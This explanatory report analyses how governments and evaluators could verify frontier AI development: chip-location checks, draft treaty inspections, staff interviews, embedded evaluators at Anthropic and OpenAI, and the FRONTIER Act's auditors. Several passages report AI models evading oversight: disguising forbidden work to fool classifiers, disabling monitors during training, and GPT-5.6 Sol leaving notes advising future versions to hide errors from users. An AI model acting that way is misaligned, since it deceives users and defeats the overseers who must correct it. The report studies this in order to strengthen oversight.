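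Several methods could reduce the number of visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers how to check that exported chips are where the buyer says they are. It rates video walkthroughs, in which a remote auditor directs the camera, as relatively established. A newer method times how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within that time must be within about 100 kilometres of the server. This is much less intrusive than a visit, but it shows only where the chip is.

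Monitoring a chip's work remotely is much further off. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate of two to five years to develop ideal on-chip monitoring that could withstand a capable state. They knew of no significant progress in the year or more since that estimate appeared. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that users, or AI models themselves, might fool software that classifies a chip's work from the outside by disguising forbidden work as something permitted. It suggests that inspectors could also review logged training data, for example by running AI-text detectors on it where a rule limits the use of machine-written text.

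None of this helps with an undeclared cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. A data centre of about that size could run 10,000 chips, enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in under ten months, so a developer willing to take longer might use a slightly smaller one to avoid detection. A domestic supervisor is better placed than a treaty inspector to find such a cluster because it can examine a company's bank payments and electricity bills, and few companies could hide the purchase of 10,000 chips from their own accountants.

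### Inspectors' rights in draft treaties

The most detailed inspection clauses for clusters are in draft treaties that no government has adopted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, published one of these drafts, by Scher and colleagues. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

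For these runs, the draft requires American and Chinese inspectors to be present at the training facility and to approve each run in writing before it starts. Either side can refuse. The inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body can demand checkpoints and order a pause. The body's staff may see the training data under supervision, with a log of what they looked at. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building.

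The draft also requires countries to put every cluster bigger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared facility. They must send the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster from an international airport within 12 hours.

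Once a cluster is declared, the country must accept "continuous on-site verification" of how it is used. The methods may include resident inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and rerunning declared work. If these don't give the technical body enough assurance, the chips must be switched off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. A domestic bill could borrow this last rule, which puts the burden of proof on the owner. Without it, a developer benefits if its cluster is too complicated to check.

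MIRI's researchers don't claim that the wording is ready to sign. In the closely related *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the drafters say they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

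### What nuclear and chemical inspections offer

The drafts take from nuclear safeguards the idea that a country declares its material and lets inspectors confirm the declaration. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Most of that equipment operates when no inspector is present, so the nuclear precedent supports continuous monitoring at least as strongly as it supports visits.

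An important difference from nuclear inspection is that a finished training run leaves no residue on a chip. Nuclear inspectors can wipe a surface and find particles of enriched uranium long after enrichment has stopped. Shavit's snapshots are in effect an attempt to create a similar trace.

The Chemical Weapons Convention adds challenge inspections, which one member can request at any site in another. Under what the convention calls managed access, the inspected country may protect its secrets by removing sensitive papers, covering equipment, logging off computers or asking the inspectors to pick a limited number of buildings at random. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has concealed has no prohibited purpose. Nuclear inspectors work under a similar arrangement, which also protects commercial secrets.

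Some managed-access measures used at chemical plants would suit a data centre well. Inspectors could choose racks at random, as in Shavit's sampling, and use a hash to check a set of weights without reading them. But logging off the computers, a minor precaution at a chemical plant, would hide most of what an inspector comes to a cluster to see. Managed-access rules for AI would have to specify which screens and logs must stay available, such as the job schedule and the meter readings.

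The convention's timetable would also need to change. A country has up to 108 hours after inspectors enter its territory to let them into the disputed part of a site. That may be tolerable where the evidence is a contaminated reactor vessel, but a two-terabyte checkpoint can be sent off-site over a fast connection in about half an hour. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well managed access works against a country determined to hide something.

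MIRI's draft includes a form of managed access, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at more sensitive sites. These include military and intelligence data centres, whose owners would otherwise never agree to take part. The risk is that a government would put a forbidden project at one of these sites. Scher and colleagues say the sites would still need verification, but the automated methods that would have to replace inspectors are the ones that need the most research.

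### Whether the owner of the cluster is bound

Where a developer rents its chips, an access right may also need to bind the cloud company that owns them. MIRI's draft addresses this by having the cluster's operator declare what the chips are used for. Other treaty proposals often leave cloud companies out, and only two of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would require computing providers to verify who their customers are.

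The FRONTIER Act, which was still before House committees in September 2026 according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, requires only the developer to give access. The largest developers must let a licensed auditor see the "materials, records, personnel, systems" it reasonably needs. A developer that rents its cluster could hand over its bills, its job logs and a login to the rented machines, but it could not provide the host's meter readings or let the auditor into the host's building. An auditor who wanted to know whether the developer had rented a second cluster would have to take the developer's word or find the payments in its accounts.

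The bill's registration form would not help much either. Developers must list their principal place of business and all their offices in the United States, but they don't have to say where they train their models.

Smaller developers do not have to give an auditor access. The licensed auditor has access only to developers with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A simpler annual audit, which also includes access, starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. A well-funded start-up could therefore rent a cluster and train a model above the threshold without giving any auditor access, although it would still have to publish a report on release and tell the government about serious incidents.

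In an emergency, the bill would also apply to a host. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend training if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would also bind anyone who knew of it and acted in concert with the developer, so a cloud company that knowingly kept the chips running for the suspended training could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day. But the government would have had no right to ask the host about the training before the order.

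The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the European Commission's access rules leave much the same gap because both place duties on developers, although the Commission's rules also cover the infrastructure that hosts a model. Cloud companies that also train frontier models would have to give access as developers under any of these laws, but probably not to their customers' work.

Legislators could close most of the gap without on-site inspections of cloud companies. They could require hosts to report any customer that used more than, say, a million chip-days in a year, and to keep those customers' job and power records. The report would contain no weights or data. Hosts already measure this use to invoice customers.

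## Staff interviews and evaluators working inside companies

An inspector can tell from electricity readings and job logs that a large training run took place in April. The inspector has to ask the people who worked on it to find out who wanted the run, who objected and what happened to the results.

Employees know which records exist. A company that receives a request for "all evaluations of hacking ability" might send one folder, while an engineer would remember that another team ran the most worrying tests and never filed them. Employees also know which warnings managers overruled, since people often give such warnings in meetings where nobody takes minutes. They can also explain what a log means. During METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which the investigators might never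 have worked out from the transcripts.

METR combined interviews with records again at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic gave METR internal data over about eleven weeks and let it interview staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. METR had also read a private version of that report, so outsiders can't tell how much the interviews contributed.

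Staff can be mistaken or biased. An engineer may know only one part of a project, misremember a date, hold a grudge, or own shares that would lose value after a bad finding. An interview is therefore most useful when it leads the inspector to a document or helps explain one.

### What an interview right has to settle

A law that says only that officials "may interview staff" leaves a company plenty of room to make the interviews useless.

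Inspectors should choose whom they interview, because a company would probably send managers who have rehearsed with lawyers. Inspectors need a staff list to do this, and their right to choose should extend to contractors and former employees. Employees should also be able to approach the inspector. At American nuclear plants, federal rules let any worker privately report a suspected violation to an inspector during an inspection.

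An employee is unlikely to say that a manager ignored a warning while that manager or the company's lawyer is in the room. The Occupational Safety and Health Act, the statute at issue in *Barlow's*, lets inspectors question employees privately. Under Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, a witness who appears under subpoena may bring a lawyer of their own choice, but the Commission can exclude a lawyer who also represents someone else, such as the company, if it has concrete evidence that the lawyer's presence would obstruct the inquiry.

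A legal duty to answer questions helps employees who want to talk, as well as compelling those who don't. An employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement can tell the company that the law required an answer. In the United States, bank examiners can also put a bank's officers under oath. Individuals there can still refuse to give answers that would incriminate them, but companies cannot.

The law has to specify what officials may do with interview answers. An engineer who fears prosecution over a mistake will say as little as possible. Legislators could let officials use an interview against the company but not against the interviewee, except to prove that the interviewee lied. They would also have to decide whether the company can read the interview notes, because if the team had only five people, the company would quickly work out who said what.

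Protection from retaliation is the hardest part to get right, because an employer that wants to punish someone for talking can nearly always give another reason for it. How well the protection works depends largely on who has to prove the real reason, how soon a court or tribunal decides, and whether the employee can get the job back.

### What AI laws and bills provide

European officials have the clearest power to question staff, but it covers little of what they would most want to know. Article 75a of the AI Act lets them question staff during an inspection, but only at premises in the Union and under the rules for AI systems, so they can't use it to question a safety researcher in San Francisco. Articles 91 and 92, which cover the models themselves, give officials no express right to question a named employee. Officials can hold a "structured dialogue" about the company's tests and safeguards,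 but the company presumably decides whom to send.

The Digital Services Act does better because it lets the Commission question staff during an inspection and also interview anyone who consents, which could include a former employee.

In the United States, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's list of what a developer must provide does not mention people, so a company could answer in writing and keep its engineers away from officials. The FRONTIER Act does mention access to personnel, but for licensed auditors.

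Legislators have done more for employees who come forward on their own. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or from using contracts to stop them from reporting it. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which leaves out most engineers. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the statute or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had independent, legitimate reasons to dismiss the person anyway.

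The AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects workers of every kind, and an employer that punishes someone after a protected report must prove it had justified grounds. It is doubtful how much this would help an engineer employed in California.

SB 53 and the European directive protect reports only to certain recipients. SB 53 covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not cover reports to a nonprofit evaluator, even one the company has invited in. The European directive protects disclosure to the public only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, would protect reports to federal regulators, law enforcement,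 Congress and supervisors, leaving much the same gap. The gap matters because the outsiders who questioned developers' staff in 2026 came mostly from nonprofits.

### The September promises and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators. Anthropic says they would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would do the same. He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

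On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes the companies' pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. This commits them to much less than Altman had promised, since a company could arguably meet the pledge by having an accounting firm spend a week reading its policies.

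Companies have given evaluators very little time when nothing required them to give more. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, but gave it only four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

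### Anthropic, Accenture and METR

In mid-September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. Tom's Guide reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

Accenture also has a joint business group with Anthropic, under a partnership they announced in December 2025, that promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. A critical report by one part of Accenture could therefore hurt sales in another. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. When NPR asked about the conflict, Accenture pointed to press releases that didn't mention the conflict, and Anthropic did not respond.

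The letter's rule is sensible and would exclude Accenture, but evaluators that do no commercial business with AI companies can still have other ties to them. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on both nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise will probably have had some contact with the industry. Financial ties are easier to avoid. METR, for example, announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

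METR received much deeper access than Anthropic's other evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Its stated aim was to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

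Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six independent evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. This comes close to a right to talk to anyone, since an evaluator can follow up a remark over lunch without asking a manager. The day before the arrangement was announced, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, but it is unclear from the published terms whether a manager may sit in on a formal interview.

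Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture (their internal design) are off limits to the embedded team. Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak, since evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, where the stakes justify it. METR has to keep the embedded team's work from other METR staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

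The architecture is a serious omission because some designs would let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people cannot read. An evaluator who does not know the design may struggle to judge how far to trust the written chain of thought. Anthropic has at least said publicly what it is withholding, so readers can take the omission into account.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Evaluators in the lowest of the three access tiers Anthropic is developing carry out narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio started in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters reports that Anthropic described all its partnerships other than METR's as early-stage, with more limited access. That presumably includes Accenture's, although Accenture's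 evaluators were also supposed to have employee-like access.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

While OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators, it fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, over their contact with outsiders. Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical point of contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of the three researchers' dismissal. In September, OpenAI's security team called them into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Security officers found that some of them had used disappearing messages with this person on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI called all three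 to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

OpenAI says that three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published. It denies firing them for raising safety concerns and says it has never dismissed anyone for that. An earlier statement, quoted in the newsletter thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, accused them of mishandling information "outside established company procedures".

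The three say OpenAI's reasons were a pretext. Korbak wrote that the company told him only orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and did not say what he had done or when. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Their letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

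Outsiders can't tell from the public record whether OpenAI's account is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with leaking secrets, but many security-minded people use them routinely. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and it may have good reason not to, since the evidence could contain the secrets it wants to protect. If its account is right, its complaint was legitimate, because a developer has to be able to stop staff from passing on its designs.

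The effect on other staff is likely to be bad on either account. They know that three colleagues lost their jobs after talking to outside evaluators, but they don't know what the three did wrong. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. A cautious employee would tell evaluators only what a manager had already approved.

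Whistleblower laws might not protect staff who speak privately to an evaluator. SB 53, for example, would probably not protect a private message to METR, however alarming its content, because the message is not a report to the attorney general or to a manager. Staff could safely speak to an evaluator only if the law protected such conversations or the company gave clear written permission.

### Apollo's terms at OpenAI

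On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors will receive some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's own researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible. OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord.

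Apollo Research has described its terms in the most detail. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under human control. The concern has some basis. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions advising future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users.

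Apollo will examine four questions:

1. Does training reward subversion?
2. Can tests provoke it?
3. Does it happen when OpenAI's staff use models internally?
4. Would the reasoning behind it be detectable?

To answer the first question, Apollo can read the model's reasoning during training alongside the rewards it received. If the model disabled a monitor and still earned a high score, training may have taught it to do so again. Apollo can also question checkpoints from different stages, which would help show when the behaviour began. OpenAI will supply relevant code and datasets, records of its attempts to correct bad behaviour, and cases its monitoring systems flagged. Some of the models are unreleased.

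Apollo's access to OpenAI covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material because sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can speak only to staff whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. According to Boise State Public Radio, if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

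Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and the other on tests, internal use and detectability. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot redact material because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. It calls this right to describe the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential.

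The most restrictive term, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, bars Apollo from publishing information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an authorised engineer tells Apollo that the team abandoned a test after a model learned to evade the monitor. Apollo can rely on the test results if it finds them. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, readers would learn that Apollo had asked for an attestation and not received one, but they might not learn that the test existed.

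The rule is reasonable in that employees make mistakes, and a report that repeated an unchecked remark could mislead the public and embarrass someone who had spoken loosely. But the rule most restricts information that exists only in people's memories, which is the main reason to interview them. Asking for an attestation could also expose the source, because OpenAI knows whom it authorised and could probably guess which of them made the remark. An engineer who understood this would have a good reason to keep quiet.

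### Is this employee-level access?

OpenAI describes the access as deep. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was sharing some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen because they matter to particular safety claims. OpenAI told NPR, in a statement carried by Boise State Public Radio, that embedded evaluations have no settled standards and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to talk to staff who are not on the approved list, and can ask the company for a statement about something they learned informally.

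Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI's descriptions of the work partly support her objection. They list researchers who can provide context as a resource for Apollo and Transluce, but not for METR.

The other three agreements are narrower than Apollo's in some respects. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have provisionally agreed to a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, though both sides intend a longer assessment in early 2027. It cannot publish results about models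 that are used only internally. Goodfire will study models' internal computations mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its role looks more like a contractor's than an inspector's.

Thezvi welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All three dismissed researchers called the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni wrote that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and that none of the colleagues he asked had a good answer for why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment.

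The critics are right that the pilot does not give employee-level access in any ordinary sense. The missing files are not decisive, because ordinary employees can't see everything either. But an employee can usually search for something without first defining the question, and can ask a colleague about it without getting the colleague approved. Anthropic's arrangement with METR appears to allow much of this, which suggests it is feasible. Apollo had argued that independent scrutiny required employee-level access, and it calls the pilot an ambitious first step, according to El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad*.

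Narrow access can still produce good work. In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. That job had a clear target, but Apollo's third question is much harder to answer from selected records. Showing that models have not attempted subversion inside the company requires some confidence that nobody left out the relevant cases. Researchers at Nightingale have warned that the limits on access may prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), and they are probably right, at least on this question.

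### What a supervisor could demand

A supervisor with statutory powers would not have to negotiate terms. The table compares the two most detailed contracts with what a law could reasonably provide.

| | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | A supervisor under a well-drafted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom can it question? | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised | Staff generally, with some subjects excluded | Anyone it names, including former staff and contractors |
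| What is off limits? | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods, and some material within them | Customer data, privileged material and, normally, architecture | Privileged material |
| How can it use what staff say? | It can publish only with OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | It can publish subject to narrow redactions | As evidence, without the company's consent |
| What if the company refuses? | Apollo can describe the limits publicly | METR can dispute redactions publicly | Fines or a court order |

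A supervisor could also ask about matters that neither side would normally put in a contract, such as whether executives overruled the safety team before a launch. It could interview Balesni, Korbak and Wang about what they saw, and the law could void any confidentiality clause that prevented them from answering. American securities law already similarly forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In the United States, lying to a federal official about something material is generally a crime even without an oath, whereas an employee who misleads Apollo mainly risks embarrassment.

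Officials can sometimes get testimony without a supervision law. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in and what he described as dozens of other incidents, ITPro reports. If the case proceeds, his lawyers should be able to question OpenAI's staff under oath. But the questioning would come after the harm had occurred, cover only matters relevant to the case, and take place with the company's lawyers present. A supervisor could have questioned the same staff in May, when the first warning signs appeared.

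People tend to be guarded in a compulsory interview with an official who can fine their employer. A researcher may tell a METR evaluator at the next desk something she would never say to that official. Supervisors should therefore want embedded evaluators to continue their work, with a legal right to tell supervisors anything a company will not let them publish. If OpenAI refused an attestation, Apollo could then tell the supervisor what an engineer had said, and the supervisor could question that engineer in private.

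## Inspection by licensed auditors

A government can license private auditors to inspect developers instead of employing inspectors itself. It requires developers to admit the auditors, reads their reports, and can revoke the licence of any auditor that proves careless or too close to the industry. Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no corporate donations, developed this model for AI and promotes it to policymakers across the United States.

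The main attraction of licensed auditors is flexibility. Each auditor proposes its own methods, and officials decide whether those methods are good enough for a license, so Congress doesn't have to write technical standards that may soon be out of date. King supports the bill largely for this reason in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It went to two committees the same day and does not appear to have moved since. Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, but ten days later Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Politico story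 saying that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The July bill is still the only complete text, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

### Two kinds of audit

For developers above its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the bill requires two different audits, depending on the developer's size.

| | Compliance audit | Licensed assessment |
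|---|---|---|
| Which developers? | "Large": over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in three years | "Very large": over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in three years |
| What does the auditor decide? | Whether the developer follows its own published safety framework | Whether the framework and the developer's practices are good enough |
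| Who can do it? | Any competent third party, if neither side has a financial interest in the other | A body with a licence from the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post |
| How often? | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |

Very large developers need both. The June draft of the bill gave both jobs to licensed auditors for every large developer, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an industry objection to that draft's "aggressive auditing regime". The July version needs far fewer licensed auditors.

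The Under Secretary can raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but can't lower them. This is a mistake, because developers are learning to train equally capable models with less computing power. A model just below the computing threshold in 2029 could be more dangerous than one above it today.

### The compliance auditor

The developer must give the compliance auditor timely access to "all materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information the auditor reasonably needs. These words are broad enough to cover training logs, abandoned tests and private interviews with engineers.

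However, the developer can restrict how the auditor works. To protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, for example, it may forbid note-taking, stop the auditor from copying or removing anything, and require the auditor to review material on its premises. The bill doesn't require these restrictions to be reasonable.

A ban on copying would hinder auditors most when there are too many files to read. METR's investigators got through OpenAI's transcripts only by having an AI model analyse them. An auditor who couldn't copy the files would have to run that analysis on the developer's computers, probably with the developer's software. A ban on notes would make it hard even to compare two engineers' accounts of the same test. The auditor's report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, but the bill doesn't expressly require the report to list what the developer withheld.

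### The licensed auditor

A licensed auditor gets the same kinds of access, on request and without redactions. The developer may impose only "reasonable" security protocols that are "narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information". This standard would probably rule out a blanket ban on notes but allow a rule that notes on a model's architecture must stay in the building. The auditor's report must describe any material limit on scope, access or information. The auditor's lead partner must also certify that the report omits nothing material, so leaving out such a limit would make the certification false.

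The access clause doesn't name any particular technical material. The bill lists model weights, training data, source code and evaluation results as things an auditor might need, but only in the clause that stops states from requiring access to them. A developer might argue that Congress deliberately left weights out of the federal right. The argument is weak because "all other information" is very broad, but legislators could rule it out by repeating the list in the access clause.

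If a developer refuses access, the auditor can refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue for up to $1 million per violation per day. The European Union can fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it obstructs an inspection. That maximum exceeds $1 million for any company with an annual turnover above $7.3 billion, so the American fine would be a weaker deterrent for the biggest developers.

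Using private auditors would not necessarily avoid the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules, though it upheld the tests. The FRONTIER Act is less vulnerable to a Fourth Amendment challenge than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because a judge would hear the company's objections before it had to pay any fines. But the fines could still build up during the case, which would discourage a company from pursuing even a reasonable objection.

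### What the licensed auditor has to judge

The licensed auditor decides whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

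Competent auditors could disagree enormously about whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. Suppose one auditor thinks a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping to cause an epidemic that kills a million people, for an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. Another auditor, with the same test results, puts the chance at 1 in 100,000, for an expected toll of ten. If the model's benefits were worth 100 lives a year, the developer, which chooses its own auditor, would fail with the first and pass with the second.

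Licensing is meant to limit this problem. An applicant must submit a plan setting out its tests and metrics, how it will keep them up to date and how it will check that developers fix the weaknesses it finds. The Under Secretary must be satisfied that every part of the plan is adequate. But officials could approve two sound sets of methods that lead to different verdicts, because there is no agreed way to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened.

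### What reaches the Under Secretary

The auditor sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer has no formal chance to edit it first. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will respond to the recommendations, and the auditor has seven more days to judge whether that response is adequate. The Under Secretary receives the auditor's opinion and a summary of the main findings within 30 days of the report.

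If new information undermines an earlier finding, the auditor must file a supplemental report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. If the auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development or use. For less urgent problems, the bill doesn't expressly require the developer to carry out the auditor's recommendations. The developer must explain what it intends to do, and the auditor can call that response inadequate, but officials would need some other rule to force a change.

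The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings, see whether the developer has fixed a problem, or respond to a significant change in risk, such as a serious incident. The order can go to "a licensed IVO", which need not be the one the developer hired. The access clause also refers to "an IVO", so the Under Secretary could arguably send in a second auditor. This is the closest the bill comes to sending a government inspector.

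Officials have no power to enter a developer's premises. The auditor and the developer must each keep the unredacted report and its "supporting materials" for five years and give them to the Under Secretary and the Attorney General on request. If the developer did not let the auditor copy a transcript, officials could still obtain it from the developer. But they could not use this right to obtain a log that the auditor never looked at, because it would not have supported the report. The bill also gives them no general right to demand documents.

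The penalties also have a gap. The bill lists the breaches for which a very large developer can be fined, but leaves out the duties to keep supporting materials and to give them to officials. The Attorney General could ask a court to order the developer to hand over the materials, but the order wouldn't help if they no longer existed.

### The redacted compliance audit

Officials' access to the compliance audit is less clear, because two parts of section 4 support different readings. Section 4(c) requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the Under Secretary and the Attorney General. Under section 4(c)(5), both officials can also request access to the report, "redacted consistent with subsection (f)". These provisions seem to prevent them from seeing anything the developer has removed.

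However, section 4(f)(2)(C) requires a developer that redacts anything it publishes under section 4, including the compliance report, to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

A developer would argue that section 4(c)(5) prevails because it deals specifically with audit reports. It could add that the bill expressly gives officials unredacted reports from licensed auditors, so Congress must have meant to treat compliance audits differently. The Under Secretary would reply that the developer can obey both provisions by sending everyone the redacted report and also sending the Under Secretary the full one. The Under Secretary's reading is better because subsection (f) permits redactions on the condition that the Under Secretary receives the full text. A developer that withheld the full text would not be redacting "consistent with" that subsection.

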